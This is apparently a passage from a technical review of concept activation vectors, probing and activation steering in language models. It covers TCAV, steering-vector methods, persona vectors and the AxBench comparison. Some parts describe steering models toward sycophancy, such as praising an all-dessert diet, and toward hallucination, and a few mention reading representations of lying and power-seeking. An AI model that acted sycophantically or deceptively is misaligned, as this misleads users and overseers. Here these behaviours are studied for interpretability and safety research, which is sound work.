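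In 2016, White used the same vectors both to change attributes and, as linear classifiers, to recognise them. Across the 40 attributes, the classifiers averaged 86 percent accuracy with one kind of generative model and 84 percent with another. Rare attributes such as baldness partly inflate these averages, because always answering "no" would also score well on them. For smiling, which is common, accuracy was 87 percent with the first model but only 68 percent with the second.

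*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced its example faces for smiling and sex, then computed attribute vectors from the boundary of a linear classifier, as TCAV does for CAVs. Moving along one of these vectors produces a series of faces in which one attribute gradually changes. People can inspect these faces and show them to another network, which they can't do with a TCAV sensitivity.

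### From pictures to text

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adapted their approach from an image generator. They attached a small classifier, for example one for positive sentiment, to the language model GPT-2. Before each new token, they calculated how to change the stored activations for the earlier text to raise the classifier's score, and shifted them in that direction in three to ten small steps. Following the classifier alone soon produces unrealistic text that scores highly without having the intended attribute, so they also shifted the activations towards text that the original model gave a high probability. Their method recalculates the shift for every token, so there is no single vector for "positive".

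In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for fixed vectors that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They called these steering vectors, and they recovered almost every sentence they tried. Each vector represented a sentence rather than a concept, but they also found a direction for sentiment by subtracting the average vector for 100 negative restaurant reviews from the average for 100 positive ones. Adding enough of this direction changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty".

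Two papers from 2023 made the vectors much easier to compute. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues) subtracted average activations for false answers from those for true ones, and used linear probes to decide where in the model to add the result. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues) needed only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's.

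| Paper | What changes the text | Earlier work it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | Gradients of a classifier, recalculated for each token | A 2017 image generator |
| Subramani and colleagues | Vectors found by a search, and differences between their averages | Earlier work on controlling text, including Dathathri's |
| Li and colleagues | A difference of means, in places chosen by probes | Linear probes, and the two papers above |
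| Turner and colleagues | The difference between two prompts | Word vectors, the smile vector, and the first two papers above |

The last three papers in the table do not cite TCAV. The clearest link between research on images and research on text is that Turner and colleagues cite both Larsen and White for the smile direction. Turner and colleagues say that Li's group developed its method independently, but Li and colleagues cite an earlier blog post by Turner's group as previous work.

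Two of Li's co-authors, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, had also co-written the TCAV paper, so they knew about CAVs. The missing citation therefore suggests that the group saw its work as a way to control text rather than to explain a classifier.

TCAV drew on similar sources. Kim and colleagues cite word vectors, linear probes and two 2017 papers on generative models, but not Radford, Larsen or White. Steering vectors are therefore better described as having similar origins to TCAV than as derived from it. Both methods apply word-vector arithmetic inside a larger network.

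### Probes and random labels

Language researchers had separately been fitting probes to activations, and by 2019 they had found that probes could recover parts of speech, word forms, sentence structure and some aspects of meaning. They also worried about what a high score meant, since a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using sentences in which every word had one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a verb, for instance. These tags say nothing about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's accuracy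 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones is its selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags, but it was much better at memorising. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so using a linear probe does not fully prevent memorisation.

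Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Others objected that the control differs too much from the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which would be a poor way to learn grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method, which gets the language model to produce the tags, reached 74 percent on random tags, about 20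 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Random tags still depend on which word is present, and a language model's activations contain that information, so success on the control need not come from the probe alone.

Researchers use a control task to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation, and TCAV's test with random pictures to check whether a concept's effect on a class is more consistent than chance would explain. Memorisation is a smaller worry for a CAV tested on new pictures, because a classifier trained on randomly labelled pictures should get only about half of the new ones right. In text, the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised a word's label can still label that word correctly in the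 test.

Neither check detects entanglement. If the polite examples used to train a politeness probe were longer than the others, the probe might respond to sentence length instead of politeness. It would still easily outperform a probe trained on random labels, and its direction might also affect the output consistently.

Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a model uses a property, because it erases the property and checks whether BERT does worse. They also erase random directions for comparison, much as TCAV uses random CAVs. Erasing a property is a much larger change than TCAV's small step, which makes it more informative for most purposes but also more likely to remove other things along with the property.

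This work had shown that a model can contain information it doesn't use. Probing researchers treated that as a reason for caution, but Li and colleagues saw an opportunity. They tested LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. A probe on one small part of the model distinguished true answers from false ones 83 percent of the time, and they reported that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. They reasoned that if the model represents the truth but doesn't output it, pushing its activations in the "true" direction might help.

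### The direct heirs of CAVs

At the end of the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues suggested applying the method to other kinds of data, including sequences. They also suggested using it on a network that outperforms people, so that people could learn from the network's concepts. Researchers have since tried both.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Been Kim and Wattenberg, looked for human chess concepts in its network. They fitted linear probes for concepts such as which side has the more valuable pieces, at different layers and points in training. Many concepts became readable as training went on, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

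Chess avoids one of TCAV's main difficulties. A computer can calculate many of these concepts exactly from the position on the board, so nobody has to choose 30 pictures that may not show the intended concept. As with any probe, though, the results don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose a move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, reversed the procedure and looked for concepts that people might not have. They searched for vectors that separated lines of play AlphaZero preferred from ones it rejected. They kept a vector only if it seemed new compared with human games and if another version of the network could learn the concept from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

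The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the study tested a concept without relying on its name. The researchers started with a vector and tested whether people could learn something from it, whereas with stripes, a researcher starts with the label and checks whether the vector matches it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explicitly applied CAVs to text generation in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). They compute a CAV from prompts as TCAV does from images, but don't need TCAV's score. To control toxicity, sentiment and style, they add the CAV to the model's activations or subtract it from them as the model generates text. They use the CAV's linear classifier to calculate how much to add or subtract.

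### Reading and control in one programme

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. They divide it into reading, which means finding where a model represents a concept, and control, which means changing that representation to alter the model's behaviour. Turner's group had concentrated on control. Zou, Phan and colleagues study concepts such as truthfulness, morality and emotion, and processes such as lying and seeking power. They hope this research could help people notice when a model is lying and make it more honest.

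Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by tracing the connections between its parts. They argue that tracing connections has worked for simple mechanisms but takes a lot of manual work, and that some behaviour is easier to understand from patterns across many neurons. They borrow the distinction from neuroscience, where researchers disagree about whether to explain thought through connections between cells or through the activity of whole populations of cells.

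Zou and colleagues write that this second view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", which is hard to reconcile with their account of earlier work. They cite TCAV and Net2Vec for finding concepts as directions, Radford and colleagues for editing generated images, McGrath and colleagues for the chess concepts, and Elazar and colleagues for erasing what a probe can read. However, none of those papers proposed studying directions as a general way to make AI systems safer. Zou and colleagues' main contributions were the scope of the programme and its focus on language models.

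In their basic reading method, Zou and colleagues specify a concept through prompts rather than by collecting labelled examples. They insert a text into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of, say, honesty in it, and record the activations as the model is about to answer. For a process such as lying, they compare activations from a prompt that calls for lying with those from a prompt that doesn't. By default they don't label the individual texts, which they see as an advantage because human labels can be biased and people could not label a concept that only a superhuman model understands.

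The researcher still chooses the texts and the wording of the question. Asking about "honesty" may produce activations that partly reflect how the model responds to the word itself, just as a CAV for "CEO" may partly represent suits.

### From class scores and photographs to open-ended text

TCAV needs a fixed output to explain, such as the score for "zebra". A language model scores every possible next token, but no single token stands for an honest or polite answer. The effect of a steering vector also builds up, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers therefore have to let the model write and then judge the text, using people, word counts or other models. Turner and colleagues, for example, counted wedding-related words to see whether a "weddings" vector had worked. A poor method of judging can make a vector look better or worse than it is,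 a problem that TCAV's score doesn't have.

Moving from photographs to prompts made the examples easier to control, because researchers could write two sentences that differed in one word instead of searching for two photographs that differed only in whether they contained stripes. The choice of contrast still matters. In one example, Turner and colleagues found that "Love" minus a blank prompt failed to turn a hateful sentence into a kind one, but "Love" minus "Hate" could.

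Using a single pair of prompts is convenient, but it leaves no equivalent of TCAV's significance test, because nothing varies from run to run. Turner and colleagues also say that they tried different pairs until they found ones that worked. That is reasonable for showing that steering is possible, but we can't estimate from their best examples how often a new pair would succeed.

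## How does adding a concept vector steer a language model?

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They write some prompts that lead the model to write positively and others that lead it to write negatively, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. In the simplest recipe, they subtract the second set's average activation from the first set's to get a steering vector, v. While the model continues a new review, they replace its activation a at that layer with

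a′ = a + s·v

and let the remaining layers compute the next token from a′. The number s is the steering strength. For example, if the positive prompts average (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). An activation of (0, 2) becomes (1, 1.5) with a strength of 0.5 and (4, 0) with a strength of 2. A strength of −0.5 gives (−1, 2.5), a push towards the negative prompts. The model's weights don't change, so setting s to zero restores the original behaviour.

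The researcher also has to choose a layer, a strength, and which token's activation to record. They normally try several settings on prompts that they didn't use to compute v, then test the best setting on a third set of prompts. The third set matters because the prompts used to pick the best of 30 layers will usually make that layer look slightly better than it is.

### One pair of prompts or hundreds

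Turner and colleagues call their method activation addition. They pad the shorter of their two prompts until both have the same number of tokens, then subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, token by token:

v = h(p₊) − h(p₋)

Here p₊ is the prompt with the desired property, p₋ is its opposite, and h gives the activations at the chosen layer. The result has a separate vector for each token position. Turner and colleagues align these vectors with a chosen position in the user's prompt and add them there, so the vectors affect later tokens only through the model's processing of the earlier ones.

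Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations containing a wedding-related word from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. It also improved the model's predictions of sentences from web pages about weddings, while predictions of unrelated sentences stayed about as good as before. This result is more convincing than the word count, because a vector that just forced the word "wedding" into everything would have made the unrelated predictions worse.

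A single pair of prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers usually cite the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. They record the activation at the letter and average the n differences:

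v = (1/n) × Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter)]

The topic and wording of the question cancel out within each pair, but the difference between the answer letters remains. If the matching answer were always A, the vector would largely represent that difference. The letters cancel out in the average only if the matching answer is A about half the time. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they could always separate them by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

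They then add v to every token after the user's prompt. In one example, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when the vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) is added at a strength of 2, and recommends a balanced diet when the vector is subtracted.

On multiple-choice questions, adding the vector for hallucination (making things up) raised the average probability of the made-up answer from 0.54 to 0.78 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The sycophancy vector did worse on this test. Subtracting it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60, instead of raising it.

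### Selected attention heads

Inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, changes smaller parts of the model. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer has several of them. Li and colleagues run questions with true or false answers through the model, record each head's output at the last token, and train a separate probe on each head. Many of the probes do no better than chance, so they rank the heads by probe accuracy on held-out answers and steer only the best ones. For each selected head, they calculate

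new output = old output + α·σ·θ

The vector θ has length 1 and points from the head's average output for false answers to its average output for true ones. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the push. Multiplying by σ gives a larger push to heads whose outputs normally vary more along θ.

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15, which shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations. This is far outside the head's usual range, although each head supplies only a small part of what its layer adds to the residual stream.

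The score multiplies how often answers were true by how often they were informative. The original model scored 30.5 percent. Steering every head raised this to 35.4 percent, and steering only the selected heads raised it to 42.3 percent, with the strength tuned separately for each. Steering along random directions gave 31.2 percent, so steering in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the gain.

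The added vector is the same for every input, so a developer can also store it in the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer always adds. The steered model then takes no longer to run than the original.

### The main axis of the differences

Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. They pair up activations and subtract, as in the methods above. But instead of averaging the differences, they use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If dᵢ are the differences, with their average already subtracted, the concept direction is the unit vector u that maximises

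Σ (u·dᵢ)²

Subtracting the average difference before PCA causes a problem when every difference points the same way. Suppose four honest-minus-dishonest differences are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), where the first number represents honesty and the second is noise. The average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves only the noise, so PCA would return the second axis. For processes such as honesty, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. Reversing the first and third gives (−3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1), whose average is zero, so PCA returns the first axis.

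PCA finds an axis but doesn't determine which end represents honesty, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) fit equally well. Zou and colleagues use some labelled examples to choose the end and the layer, so the full procedure needs some labels even though calculating the axis doesn't. PCA also finds the axis along which the data vary most, which may not correspond to the intended concept.

Besides adding or subtracting a concept vector, researchers can use it in two other ways. One is to push an activation further in the direction it already leans, such as toward honesty or dishonesty. The other is to remove the part of the activation that lies along the vector. For example, if the vector is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

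A fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues got stronger effects by computing a new vector for each input. They ran the model on the input once with a prompt that encourages the behaviour and once with a prompt that discourages it, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. However, this method needs extra runs for every input.

### A strength for each input

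Zhang and colleagues keep the direction fixed and vary the strength. Their direction is a CAV from logistic regression, which also gives a probability. Its weights w and constant b turn an activation into a score, w·a + b, which is the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present. The CAV is w divided by its length, ‖w‖. To raise the probability to a target p, the smallest sufficient strength is

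s = (log(p/(1 − p)) − b − w·a) / ‖w‖

If the probability is already high enough, the strength s is zero. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −15 and the target for "positive tone" is 90 percent, which corresponds to a score of 2.2. An activation of (4, 0) has a score of −3, so it needs a strength of (2.2 + 3)/5 = 1.04. An activation with a score of −1 needs only 0.64. A fixed strength of 0.64 would leave the first activation short of the target, while 1.04 would push the second past it.

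The formula guarantees that the classifier will give the new activation a probability of 90 percent, but it doesn't guarantee how the later layers will respond. When Zhang and colleagues steered away from toxic language, the calculated strengths correlated only weakly with a separate program's toxicity ratings of the prompts (0.23 in one version of the method and 0.15 in the other).

The same approach can handle several concepts at once by searching for the smallest total strength that meets every target. Zhang and colleagues combined positive sentiment, formality and the topic of sports. As they raised the target for sports, the text became more about sports, while sentiment and formality changed little. When they instead added fixed multiples of vectors computed by Turner's method, the sports content barely increased, while sentiment and formality changed a lot. With the sports vector alone,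 the model described a stadium when asked to introduce a building.

### Vectors from a description of a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, using a method that automates the writing of the examples. The user supplies a short description of a character trait, and a language model turns it into pairs of instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, questions likely to bring it out, and a scoring guide. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge, usually another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

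*Neural Transparency* (2025) gives a typical example. It uses five pairs of instructions and 400 answers from a small Llama model. It keeps answers written under encouraging instructions only if they score above 50, and answers written under discouraging instructions only if they score below 50. It averages the activations over all the tokens in each answer, and then over the answers in each group:

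v = average for answers that show the trait − average for answers that don't

This vector is an ordinary difference of means, but the activations come from text the model wrote itself. Filtering the answers removes those in which the model did not follow its instructions. It also makes "altruistic" mean whatever the judge scores as altruistic. The instruction remains in the model's context while it answers, so the vector may partly represent having been told to be altruistic.

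Automation makes it practical to study many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240, including "acerbic" and "speculative". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steers a model with vectors for 53 traits at strengths from 0 to 2.5, to find out how the response changes with strength. The choice of model to write the instructions seems to matter little. When *PERSONA* (2026) compared several, larger ones gave only slightly better results on a personality test.

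### Recursive feature machines

Linear probes can only draw a flat boundary between two groups of activations. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, start with a classifier that can draw curved ones, called a recursive feature machine, and extract a direction from it. For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each labelled prompt.
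2. Fit a classifier that scores a new activation by its similarity to each of the recorded ones.
3. At each recorded activation, calculate the gradient gᵢ of the classifier's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest.
4. Combine the n gradients into a matrix, M = (1/n) × Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ, which records the directions that affect the score most.
5. Use M to redefine similarity, so that differences along those directions count for more, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
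6. Take the direction that M stretches most, its top eigenvector, as the concept vector.

The similarity between activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the first round, M is the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally. Suppose there are two recorded activations, with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Then M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, a gap of 1 along the first axis counts as a distance of 2, while the same gap along the second axis still counts as 1.

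If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be w at every point, and the top eigenvector would be the CAV (w divided by its length), up to sign. The method therefore differs from a linear probe only to the extent that the boundary is curved.

Beaglehole and colleagues add the resulting vectors to every token, with a separate vector for each layer. Their examples don't need to come in matched pairs. The labels can be numbers instead of yes or no, so the researchers can also steer the rating in a product review.

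A later version of this work appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the researchers identified and influenced 512 concepts, and that finding and steering one took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. The concepts belong to five groups: fears, moods, experts, personas and fondness for particular places. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that they include a fear of buttons and the persona of Ada Lovelace.

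The researchers tried 512 concepts, but they can't steer all of them in every model. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reran the method on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and it steered only 49.3 percent of the concepts. Their improved method steered about 95 percent of the same concepts in the same model. Radhakrishnan also co-led the Science study.

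### Position, layer and strength

Much of that improvement came from recording a different token. Prompts to a chat model end with a few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried the last four of these, keeping the examples and the recursive feature machines the same. The table shows the percentage of concepts they could steer:

| Token recorded | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
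|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | **61.3** |
| Second | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | **26.6** |
| Third | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | **49.3** |
| Fourth | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | **39.9** |
| Chosen for each layer | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | **78.2** |

The Science study had recorded activations at the third token, which works almost perfectly for moods and is nearly useless for fears. Someone who tested only that token might have concluded that the model has no direction for most fears, when they had just recorded the activations at the wrong token. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

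For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues looked at attention, the weight a token gives each earlier token when drawing information from it. At each layer, they chose the token that gave the most weight to the words introducing the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage.

They also used attention to replace the yes-or-no labels with graded ones. An instruction to be afraid of snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but probably not the answer to "What color is the sky?", so labelling both prompts as equally fearful gives the classifier misleading examples. With graded labels, the success rate rose above 90 percent.

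Researchers often recommend steering the middle layers, probably because earlier layers haven't yet worked out the concept and later ones leave little computation for it to influence. The results only roughly support this:

- Panickssery and colleagues had the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model. They chose the layer using the same 50 questions on which they reported the effect, so its size may be slightly overstated, but the best layers were similar for all seven behaviours.
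- Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers.
- *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through each model for every trait, without tuning it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of 28.
- For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Davarmanesh and colleagues got the best results by steering all the layers. For a 70-billion-parameter one, about 70 layers worked best, but half of the layers did about as well if they were the right ones.

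Strengths are even harder to compare, because their effect depends on the length of the vector. Adding a vector of length 10 with a strength of 1 is the same as adding a vector of length 1 with a strength of 10, if both point in the same direction. Davarmanesh and colleagues typically use strengths between −1 and 1, while Li and colleagues use a strength of 15, measured in standard deviations. A strength copied from one paper may do nothing or ruin the text when used with a vector from another.

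Within one method, a larger strength usually makes the concept more pronounced in the output, up to a point. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength because GPT-4 and human readers judged the writing worse at larger values. As Li and colleagues raised the strength, α, the model's combined score for truth and informativeness rose and then fell. The model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which counts as true but gives the user no information.

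### From TCAV's small step to a large one

TCAV and steering are closely related mathematically. Let h(a) be a number that the rest of the network computes from the activation a, such as the logit of "zebra" in an image classifier or of the next token "great" in a language model. For a small step s along v,

h(a + s·v) ≈ h(a) + s × (gradient of h at a · v)

The dot product in the brackets is TCAV's sensitivity S. TCAV therefore measures what steering would do as its strength approaches zero. But steering takes a large step, and the formula leaves out terms that grow faster than s. The first grows with s², so a step ten times as large makes that term a hundred times as large.

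The simplest example has an activation with a single number, x, and the output

h = x − 0.5x²

The slope is 1 − x, so at x = 0 it is +1. TCAV would count this as a positive sensitivity. Larger steps from zero give quite different results:

| Step | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

The prediction is almost exact for the smallest step, is twice the true value for a step of 1, and has the wrong sign for a step of 3. If this held for every input, the TCAV score would be 1, the maximum, but steering with a strength of 3 would lower the output.

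Steering can also change the output when TCAV measures no sensitivity to the concept. Suppose the output is zero until x reaches 1 and then rises by 1 for each further unit. The slope at x = 0 is zero, so TCAV would measure no sensitivity there, but adding 3 to x raises the output by 2.

In practice, researchers take large steps. Li and colleagues, for example, used a step of 15 standard deviations. The closest equivalent of steering in image classifiers is Pfau and colleagues' full step along the CAV. This step predicted the effect of real changes in contrast better than the gradient did.

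Steering a language model can also involve adding vectors at several layers and tokens. If the strengths are small, adding up the sensitivities at each place gives an estimate of the total effect. But a change at one layer also alters the activations that the next layer receives, so when Zou and colleagues compute a new vector for each input, they start with the earliest layer and apply each change before computing the next layer's vector.

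The sum also covers only the scores for the next token. If steering raises the score of "great" just above that of "dull", the model writes "great" instead, and that word affects every later token. A tiny difference in steering strength can therefore produce a completely different review, which the gradient at the first token can't predict.

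## How well do concept directions detect and steer in language models?

A concept direction that detects a concept well in text may be poor at steering a model towards it. Most early papers tested their own vectors on their own examples, which made the methods hard to compare. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods using the same concepts and training examples, with separate tests for detection and steering. It also compared them with telling the model what to write.

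### The AxBench tests

AxBench uses the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. For each of two layers in each model, it has 500 concepts, each given as a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are answers to ordinary instructions, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to include the concept. The other half are Gemma's own answers to ordinary instructions, without the concept. The detection test has about 72 texts per concept, including hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be about a savings bank. No method is trained on hard negatives, so a direction that responds to the word "bank" instead of to rivers should lose points.

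To detect a concept, Wu and colleagues take the dot product of its direction with each token's activation and combine these products into one score per text. They then calculate the AUROC for each concept and average the results over concepts.

To test steering, they add the vector while Gemma answers ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

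score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge is asked how to cook pasta. Its answer is fluent (2) and mentions the bridge (2), but only partly explains the cooking (1). The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If the answer didn't explain the cooking at all, the instruction rating would be 0, and so would the overall score. A perfect recipe that never mentioned the bridge would also score 0 overall.

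The right steering strength varies by concept, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to measure the result. The table shows averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
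| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA changes the model's behaviour by training a small set of extra weights. For steering, "prompting" means putting an instruction written by a language model before the user's instruction. For detection, it means asking a language model to rate how strongly the concept is present.

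### Detection is easy, perhaps too easy

The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were the best detectors, with no significant difference between them. All three need only a small set of labelled examples.

But a classifier that used only word counts, not Gemma's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in text written by language models. An AUROC of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence of how Gemma represents a concept, since word counts alone achieve nearly the same score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a probe could also partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. That would help less in the test, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the hard negatives too.

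A detector with a high AUROC can also produce many false alarms when the concept is rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the texts that contain the concept and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If 10 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, it flags 9 texts correctly and 99 wrongly. Wu and colleagues ran a version of the test in which only about 1 percent of the texts contained the concept. The methods ranked in roughly the same order, although linear artificial tomography performed much worse.

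### Sparse autoencoders and ReFT-r1

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

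‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise each extra feature. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, and the penalty favours the one that uses a single feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. Once an SAE is trained, a language model describes what the texts that strongly activate each feature have in common. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from these descriptions, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it, but the SAEs still did badly at both detection and steering.

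Much of the problem with detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and chose whichever feature best separated the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. The steering score stayed about the same, going from 0.165 to 0.157.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) is Wu and colleagues' own method. It learns one vector, w, for both detection and steering. A token's detection score is the dot product of its activation with w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method averages the k highest detection scores in a text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to every token's activation. It then adjusts w to make Gemma more likely to produce the example answers that contain the concept. A penalty on the remaining scores keeps the method from detecting the concept in every token.

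The difference of means, by contrast, is computed from activations alone, without using what the later layers do with them. This probably explains much of ReFT-r1's advantage in steering. But training a vector on the output isn't enough by itself. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained only to make the example answers more likely scored 0.026, the lowest of all.

### What a steering score of 0.239 means

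An answer scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and at least 1 otherwise. The difference of means averaged 0.239, so at least 76 percent of its answers scored 0, even at the best strength found for each concept. For the linear probe, at least 90 percent scored 0. Prompting averaged 0.894, so between 45 and 89 percent of its answers scored above 0.

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference of means. This raises the question of what a probe's direction represents in the model.

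Prompting also improved more with model size. On the smaller Gemma model, prompting scored about 0.7, and ReFT-r1 came close at one layer (0.633 against 0.698). On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.630.

Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, but nobody trained it to respond to added vectors, so the comparison is arguably unfair. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether a direction stands for a concept, because a vector can have a real and specific effect even if it controls the model less well than an English prompt.

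### A defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best-matched pairs of feature and tag.

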